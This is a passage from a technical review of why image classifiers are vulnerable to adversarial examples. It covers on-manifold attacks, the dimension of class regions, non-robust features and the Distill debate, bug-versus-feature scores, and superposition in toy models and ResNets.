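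They then attacked the networks by changing the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. For handwritten characters and clothing, where nobody knows the true manifold, they trained a separate image generator for each class. An image made this way counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if the network misclassifies it although the original class is still the most probable. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually needed larger changes to the pixels, but they existed in every dataset. The changes were recognisable, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

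Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. On photographs of faces, the average perturbation size led to the same conclusion, so the result does not depend on a single limit on perturbation size.

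This suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker has found by searching. They occur where the boundary crosses the manifold in the wrong place, so explaining them doesn't require a boundary that runs close to the manifold. The closest adversarial examples, which usually lie off the manifold, still need another explanation. Overfitting seems a poor one, since data that improved performance on new images left the networks just as easy to fool. However, some images from the learned generators, especially the faces, were slightly off the true manifold.

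### How much of the input space each class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues consider the whole region that a network assigns to a class, rather than just the boundary near the data. They call this region the class's perceptual manifold and define it as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. They propose that adversarial examples exist because this region spreads through so much of the input space that any image lies close to it. This explanation depends on the dimension of a region that training could shrink, rather than on the dimension of the inputs or the data, as in the concentration theorems.

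To sample the region, they started from a random noise image, with each colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They followed the gradient that raises the class's probability, clipping values to the allowed range, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the region's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

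(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. It comes out too low when there are too few samples, so it is treated as a lower bound. Strictly speaking, the region has the full 3,072 dimensions if it contains any image, because a small enough change to that image in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The estimates instead describe how widely the samples spread.

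For the ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. The gap was wider for larger images. A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a ratio above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters.

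Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently assigns a class to exponentially many images that a person would not put in that class. This gap is called exponential misalignment.

#### From dimension to distance

A simple model connects the size of the region to robustness. Suppose the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

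(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Along any one direction, the squared gap between a random point and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions, so the whole gap remains there and gives the first term. In its own d directions, the gap has a total length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers a length R of it.

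For D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The value for two random points is also roughly 500. With the radii they used, the formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The reported 50 fits the actual ellipsoid better.

Even so, the distances in this model are larger than the perturbations in real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation within the standard CIFAR-10 budget has a length of at most 1.74. In the model, spreading a region through more dimensions can bring it closer to every point, but something else would have to explain the remaining factor of about four.

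#### Eighteen networks compared

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions, and those regions should be further from a random starting point. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy, and both held. The squared distance from noise was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, and the trends also appeared in ImageNet networks.

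The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150, well above the values for natural images. Most samples from their regions looked like noise to a person, and the recognisable ones came from the lowest-dimensional classes. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of the samples were recognisable.

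These comparisons are correlational. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension, and they differed in architecture, training method and data. Low dimension may not cause robustness, because both could result from scores that change slowly as the input changes. An attack on a network with such scores needs a larger perturbation, and the search from noise must also travel further before it reaches 90%. The longer search gives the samples more opportunity to acquire a common structure, which lowers their measured dimension.

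The sampling method makes this concern more serious. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value reported for the ordinary network. If that network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny step, its samples are still almost the same noise they started from. In that case, the estimate only reflects the region's closeness to random noise and cannot independently explain it.

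Another method suggests that the high dimension is not just a product of starting from noise. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) started from training images of other classes and searched for a confident example of the target class within a random flat slice of the input space. In three-dimensional space, a line meets almost every plane but usually misses another line. Similarly, a region with many dimensions meets even low-dimensional slices. If the search starts to succeed in slices of dimension d*, the region's effective dimension is about D − d*, where D is the dimension of the input space. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this estimate exceeded 3,000 for every class.

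However, when Fort and colleagues compared networks, they found that more accurate networks, and those more robust to corrupted images, had regions of higher dimension. The findings may be compatible, because resisting corruption is different from resisting attacks and the two methods do not measure quite the same property. But it is uncertain whether lowering the dimension would make a network more robust to attacks. Testing this would require training networks specifically to lower the dimension of these regions and then attacking those networks.

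## Non-robust features: predictive patterns that people do not see

When a decision boundary tilts or runs close to the data, an attacker can cross it by changing an image in ways that look meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes do carry information about the label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. On this account, these patterns help make the network accurate but also make it vulnerable. An attacker can add the faint pattern of a dog to a picture of a cat, and the network classifies the picture as a dog although it still looks like a cat to people.

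### Useful features and robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature:

- useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0;
- robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0;
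- non-robust if it is useful on natural inputs but the average under attack falls below zero.

An attacker can therefore reverse the link between a non-robust feature and the label. Ordinary training selects features only by how useful they are, while adversarial training also penalises those whose link to the label an attacker can reverse.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calculates how much an attack weakens a linear feature. If the images have standard deviation s along the feature's direction in pixel space, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε lowers the feature's correlation with the label by exactly ε/s. For example, when ε = 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.25 if s = 10, so the feature is robust, but it falls to −0.2 if s = 1, so the feature is non-robust.

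Goh then looked for such features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The main directions of variation that contained fine, high-frequency detail were non-robust, but none of them was very useful alone. Adding many of them together produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether removing non-robust features from the training images makes ordinary training produce a more robust network. They used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design.

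1. They trained a network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they started from another training image chosen at random. They adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it responded to x.
3. They gave the rebuilt image the label of x.
4. They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

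The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so the rebuilt image should contain only the useful features that the robust network responds to. The control used the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
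| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, became much harder to fool, so the architecture and gradient descent cannot be the whole cause of vulnerability.

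The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. In a version of the experiment that rebuilt the images from random noise, robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.3% on rebuilt training images, 62.5% on rebuilt test images and 48.3% on real test images. Some robustness was therefore lost between training and test images, and some between rebuilt and real images.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

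A separate experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for a network to classify new images.

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and added an adversarial perturbation, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, to make the network give that class.
3. They relabelled the image as the target class.
4. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

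This training set looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person. A picture that clearly shows a cat may be labelled "deer", and only the perturbation connects it with deer. If perturbations merely exploited flaws in the first network, training on these pictures should not have helped the new network recognise real deer.

The researchers chose the target classes in two ways, at random and by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one in the list. They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, using a budget of 3.

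| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the nine ImageNet classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that useful non-robust features are widespread in medical image datasets too.

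### Random and fixed targets

When the targets are random, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its new label. But the perturbation may slightly alter visible, robust features as well as faint ones, and a network could learn from the changes to the robust features. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of six comments on the paper that the online journal Distill published in August 2019.

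*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker cannot change its sign. If the images are labelled at random, half of those labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs. Perturbing them towards "cat" changes their values to 1.1 and −0.9, which average 0.1. The images labelled "dog" are perturbed towards "dog" and average −0.1. A network could learn the correct rule from this small difference.

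Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features from a robust linear model. When the target labels were random, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Robust features therefore explain at least some of the 63.3% accuracy, and better robust features might explain more.

The fixed rule removes this problem because it makes visible features misleading. Every cat in the training set has the label "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would label the cats in the test set as deer. Any accuracy above chance must come from the perturbations. Goh's robust features gave 6.8% accuracy under this rule, which is below chance.

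Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the new network followed the shifted rule. It gave the correct class for 43.7% of clean test images and the next class in the list for 16.2%. When they made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% and followed the shifted rule for 65.5%. Small perturbations made with a robust network apparently contain too little evidence of the target class to outweigh what is visible in the image.

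The fixed-target result is strong evidence that natural images contain useful patterns that small perturbations can change. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary network relies on them, because the attack strengthens these patterns until the first network changes its prediction, which may make them more prominent in the perturbed images than in natural ones.

### Why the same features would cause transfer

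Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the resemblance between neural networks and a linear classifier trained on the same task, whereas Ilyas and colleagues attributed it to the data. Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of image are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features should fool them all, even if their architectures differ.

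They tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean test images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. The pattern also held when only attacks that produced the intended class counted as successful.

The features account predicts this correlation, because an architecture that can learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features from relabelled images should also learn them from natural ones. But five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation does not show whether they learn those features because of the data or because their designs resemble the ResNet-50's.

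### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, and the inputs in each follow a bell curve. The two curves have opposite averages, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, where x is the input. If the coordinates vary independently, it weights each one by its entry in μ divided by its variance.

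For example, suppose the first coordinate averages ±2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier's weights are then 0.5 and 40, and its accuracy is 98.7%, compared with 84.1% using the first coordinate alone. The class averages are 4 apart, but each is 0.125 from the decision boundary.

The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations. A change of 0.1 is two standard deviations in the second coordinate but negligible in the first. Both changes are the same size in the attacker's L2 norm. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature because a change to it can be small in the L2 norm but large in standard deviations.

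A theorem in the paper makes this more precise for an attacker who pays a penalty for longer perturbations, at a rate set by a constant C. The attack multiplies the loss contributed by a direction with variance v by

(1 + 1/(Cv − 1))²,

provided that Cv > 1. If Cv is 2 in each of two directions, both factors are 4. If the same total variance is split so that Cv is 2.8 and 1.2, the factors are 2.4 and 36. For a given total variance, the attack does least damage when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures of distance then agree.

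Adversarial training finds the same averages but acts as if the variances were larger. In place of v, the classifier uses

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where a larger budget generally means a smaller λ. As an illustration, setting 1/λ to 0.25 in the example above raises the variances from 4 and 0.0025 to about 4.49 and 0.28. The weights become 0.45 and 0.36, and the distance from each average to the boundary grows from 0.125 to 1.6. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 85%, a simple case of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

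The angle between the weights and the line joining the averages falls from 86° to 36°. Tanay and Griffin used this angle to measure boundary tilting, which they attributed to overfitting in deep networks. In this model, the strongly tilted boundary is the most accurate one possible, so more data would not straighten it.

Results for Gaussian data do not always carry over to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian classification problem in which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed the training data. Nothing similar happens with CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model illustrates how useful features can be non-robust, but the evidence that real images contain such features comes from the relabelling experiment.

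### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that exploit only the flaws of one network. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss L(f, x, t) of a network f for the target class t. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different starting weights and lowered

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

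where y is the correct class. The perturbation has to fool f while the other ten networks, f₁ to f₁₀, still give the right answer.

With a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary ones. But they produced the target class in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the new examples classified 2.5% of clean test images correctly and followed the shifted rule on 75.9%. It had learned from the visible pictures because it could learn nothing useful about the target class from the perturbations.

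Nakkiran also described a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight random noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting to the wrong labels had caused the vulnerability.

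Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a model's flaws would not be enough to make it robust. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer, and that a new network learned nothing useful from them. That fits their explanation of transfer, and the dataset fell on the same trend line as their five architectures.

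Part of their reply is less secure. They noted that networks trained on their fixed-target images relied more on the perturbations than on the visible pictures, by 43.7% to 16.2%. The reverse was true in Nakkiran's replication with an ordinary L∞ attack, where the new network was correct on 23.7% of clean images and followed the shifted rule on 40.4%. With an L2 attack, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Whether a network relies more on the faint patterns therefore depends on the details of the attack and training.

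Nakkiran and Goh also criticised the formal definition. Nakkiran argued that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, because for any robust feature there is a fragile one that takes the same values on all natural inputs. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that meets the definition, although neither of the two is both fragile and informative.

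Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that their experiment rules them out. An attack on a mixed feature would reverse only its useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained with fixed targets would learn the shifted rule and fail on clean images. Their networks did not fail, so the perturbations must have changed something useful. Finding a definition that captures this difference remained an open problem.

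### Whether the new network copies the old one

In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, until it reached 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the training images. He then discarded every image it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on those images reached 49.7% test accuracy.

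The images can even come from a different task. Wallace used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified 91.0% of real digits correctly. He concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

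Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network can have a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights and must be learning the same features, as they had proposed. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake would learn to associate green with frogs, which would also help it recognize real frogs.

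Nakkiran's examples support this reply. Their labels also come from the first network's answers, yet a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful about clean images. Agreement with the first network's answers is therefore not enough for a new network to learn useful features, and the content of the perturbation matters. Wallace's results still show that networks can learn from apparently wrong labels without adversarial examples, which makes the relabelling experiment less surprising.

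### Features that are useful only for some kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They rebuilt images from the features of ordinary and robust classifiers, following Ilyas and colleagues, and trained new networks on them with four objectives:

- supervised learning, which predicts labels;
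- contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, which removes random noise from an image.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation. They measured the features' relative usefulness by dividing this classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of a network trained with the same objective on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but 0.074 with contrastive learning.

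Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and do not capture the content of an image.

This narrows the original claim more than it contradicts it. Under the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, a feature only has to correlate with the label, and that correlation doesn't depend on how a network learns. The comparison may also disadvantage non-robust features. An image rebuilt from an ordinary network's features still looks mostly like its random starting image, and training without labels does nothing to make a network favour the faint pattern over the visible picture.

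The difference between objectives is also a matter of degree. An attack that used the full contrastive objective reduced one classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that only pushed the network's representation away from that of the original image reduced it to 33.2%. By comparison, attacking a supervised classifier with its own loss reduced its accuracy to 0.8%.

Non-robust features can also be harmful in unmodified images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary models there.

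Li and colleagues also retested the images rebuilt from a robust network. Ordinary training on these images gave a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 18.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found, and 12.4% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Training with the other learning objectives gave almost no robustness. Li and colleagues inferred that robust features alone may not make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model.

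### Faint patterns as parts of visible ones

A non-robust feature might be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to anything people see, or a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) looked for the second kind, which they describe as entangled with robust features.

They trained networks on relabelled images in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two sets of features did not overlap, accuracy should be no better than chance. With random targets, accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, but leaked robust features could explain that. With fixed targets, where using robust features lowers accuracy, it was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on nine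 ImageNet classes.

The ImageNet result is about twice the chance level, while the CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance. Both depend on the assumption that the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust features. Later work casts doubt on that assumption.

Springer and colleagues also found that networks share slightly robust features more than the most fragile ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt from another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust network, trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 1/16. Attacks designed on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially those meant to produce a particular wrong class. Transfer may therefore come from moderately fragile features tied to patterns that many networks learn.

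### Separating shared features from the flaws of one network

The Distill exchange did not settle how many ordinary adversarial examples rely on useful features and how many exploit flaws like those Nakkiran found. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions. They call an example an adversarial bug if it fools the network without adding or removing a predictive feature of the data.

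To separate the two, they trained four more networks with the same design and procedure as the attacked network but different starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs and measured how much this average changed between the original image and the adversarial example. They then divided that change by the typical difference in average output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the average about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the other class. A score near 0 means the average barely changed, so the example exploits a flaw in the attacked network.

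Two checks support the score. Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method to make adversarial examples that do not fool other networks. Training on these examples with fixed targets gave 7.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 33.4% for ordinary adversarial examples. When the researchers applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

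The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10. These attacks are probably bugs. Sharpness-aware training, in the middle column, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Budget (L∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
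| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Bugs account for many of the successful attacks at very small budgets, but at the standard budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on an ordinary network changes features that the other networks also use. The exact proportions depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, only 23.1% of the examples score below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous scale.

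Nakkiran searched for bugs at a budget of 8/255 and found them for almost every image, so the low figure at that budget does not mean that bugs are rare around an image. Ordinary attacks follow the gradient, which seems to lead towards shared features once the budget is large enough to change those features.

The score is also limited because all five networks have the same architecture and training method, so a pattern that affects all of them could reflect their common design as well as the data. This is a real possibility because Li and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the learning objective.

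Crawford and colleagues used the score to explain why sharpness-aware training gives some protection against very small perturbations. The training mainly removes bugs, which tend to lie where the loss has a narrow, steep dip. Other researchers had suggested that it teaches a network more robust features, but the average L2 perturbation needed to change the features was 0.38 with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

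They offered another explanation for the weak robustness of networks trained on rebuilt images. In their replication, such a network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Li and colleagues had suggested that robust features were not enough because model flaws remained. If so, most successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10.

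The new network had apparently learned non-robust features again. When Crawford and colleagues used its features to rebuild the images a second time, the results looked much more like images from an ordinary network than like those from the robust one. Crawford and colleagues suggest that visible patterns contain fragile but useful parts, as Springer and colleagues had argued, and that networks learn those parts in ordinary training even from images meant to exclude them.

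What a network learns therefore depends on both what the images contain and how the network processes them. Adversarial training changes this processing directly, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the resulting loss of non-robust features to less overlap in how a network stores its features.

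## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of m numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Researchers who study how networks work internally often assume that each feature the network detects, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in that space. The arrow is then the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. At most m directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a layer that stores more than m features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Several groups have proposed that superposition causes adversarial examples, because an attacker can change one stored feature by slightly changing many others.

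### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features along directions 120° apart, each of length 1. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the arrow with that feature's direction. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading of the first is

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

The last two terms are interference. When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. This works well as long as features rarely occur together.

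An attacker who can change each strength by 0.2 raises the first and lowers the other two. The reading of the first feature then rises by 0.4, twice as much as if the directions were perpendicular.

Larger layers have more overlaps to exploit. Suppose 100 features share 50 dimensions, and each pair overlaps by about 0.1, with either sign. If four features are present at strength 1, they give any absent feature a false reading of at most 0.4. The network can remove it by learning a threshold of 0.4, below which the ReLU outputs zero. Suppose an attacker then starts from an empty input and changes 99 features by 0.1 each, up or down to match the sign of their overlap with the remaining feature. Each change contributes 0.01, but together they produce a false reading of 0.99. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1, and the threshold would remove it. Gorton and Lewis explain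 that the threshold protects the network only while the total interference stays within limits, which an attacker can exceed by coordinating the features.

The attacker gains less under an L2 budget. If k features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the worst perturbation of a given length moves a reading √(k/m) times as far as it would if the feature directions were perpendicular, or 1.4 times in this example. This effect could explain the tiny perturbations that fool image classifiers only if it built up over many layers or the layers were extremely crowded. Gorton and Lewis argue that it does build up, because the false features in one layer become inputs to the next.

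### Tests in toy models

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence for this idea. In the earliest test it describes, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a small model that compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model keeps only as many features as it has dimensions when features are usually present, and stores more of them in superposition as they become rarer.

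Elhage and colleagues calculated damaging perturbations directly from the weights, limiting each one's L2 norm to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability to these perturbations rose more than threefold as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis extended this test to attacks that follow the gradient. They trained 30 models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature appeared, from every input to one in ten. They measured how much reconstruction error a perturbation of the same relative size could cause in each model. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, as expected under the hypothesis.

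Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the models differed in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs are active to transmit a perturbation.

In one clear exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped where the models stored features in opposite pairs, two per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suggest that how the features overlap matters as well as how many there are.

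They also tested the reverse prediction, that making a model robust should reduce superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension when feature rarity was held fixed. In two models they compared closely, the robust model had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. Some robust models withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

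### Measuring superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each of the classifier's activation vectors from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that more superposition should make this reconstruction harder. They trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet18 networks adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For a given number of active directions, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks have less superposition.

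Lower reconstruction error is only indirect evidence of less superposition, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the other possible causes. For example, a robust network's activity might vary in fewer ways, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not the network's features overlap.

If attacks work through interference, they should also activate many features at once. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's directions, while images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. In earlier stages, the increase was 12% to 39%. The fast gradient sign method raised the count in the last stage by 2%, so a large increase there may be typical only of strong attacks.

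Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but counted its features according to how evenly they share the layer's activity. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

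Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to several architectures trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features for simple tasks and large networks, while making the network more robust. It reduced the number for harder tasks or smaller networks. They conclude that superposition cannot be a simple, general cause of vulnerability.

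A network with spare dimensions could add features without making them overlap, so a higher feature count does not always mean more interference. Both this measure and reconstruction error also depend on how well the autoencoder finds the network's real features, which neither study could check in an image classifier.

### Classes that share too few dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer of a classifier, where the weights give the direction of each class, so they did not need an autoencoder. They first built a task with k classes, in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes a score for each class. The correct label can be recalculated after any perturbation, so an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer but not the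 correct label.

Let Wₑ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_a and w_b be the directions of the original class and the target class. The L2 perturbation that does most to raise the target's score relative to the original's is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a).

In the trained networks, the attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_b − w_a, including classes that seem unrelated to the mistake.

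Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. But the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match shows how an attack works but not why the network is vulnerable. Shi and colleagues make the same point.

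Three other experiments could have counted against superposition as the cause:

- With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.
- With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose.
- When training kept one class perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its evidence alone.

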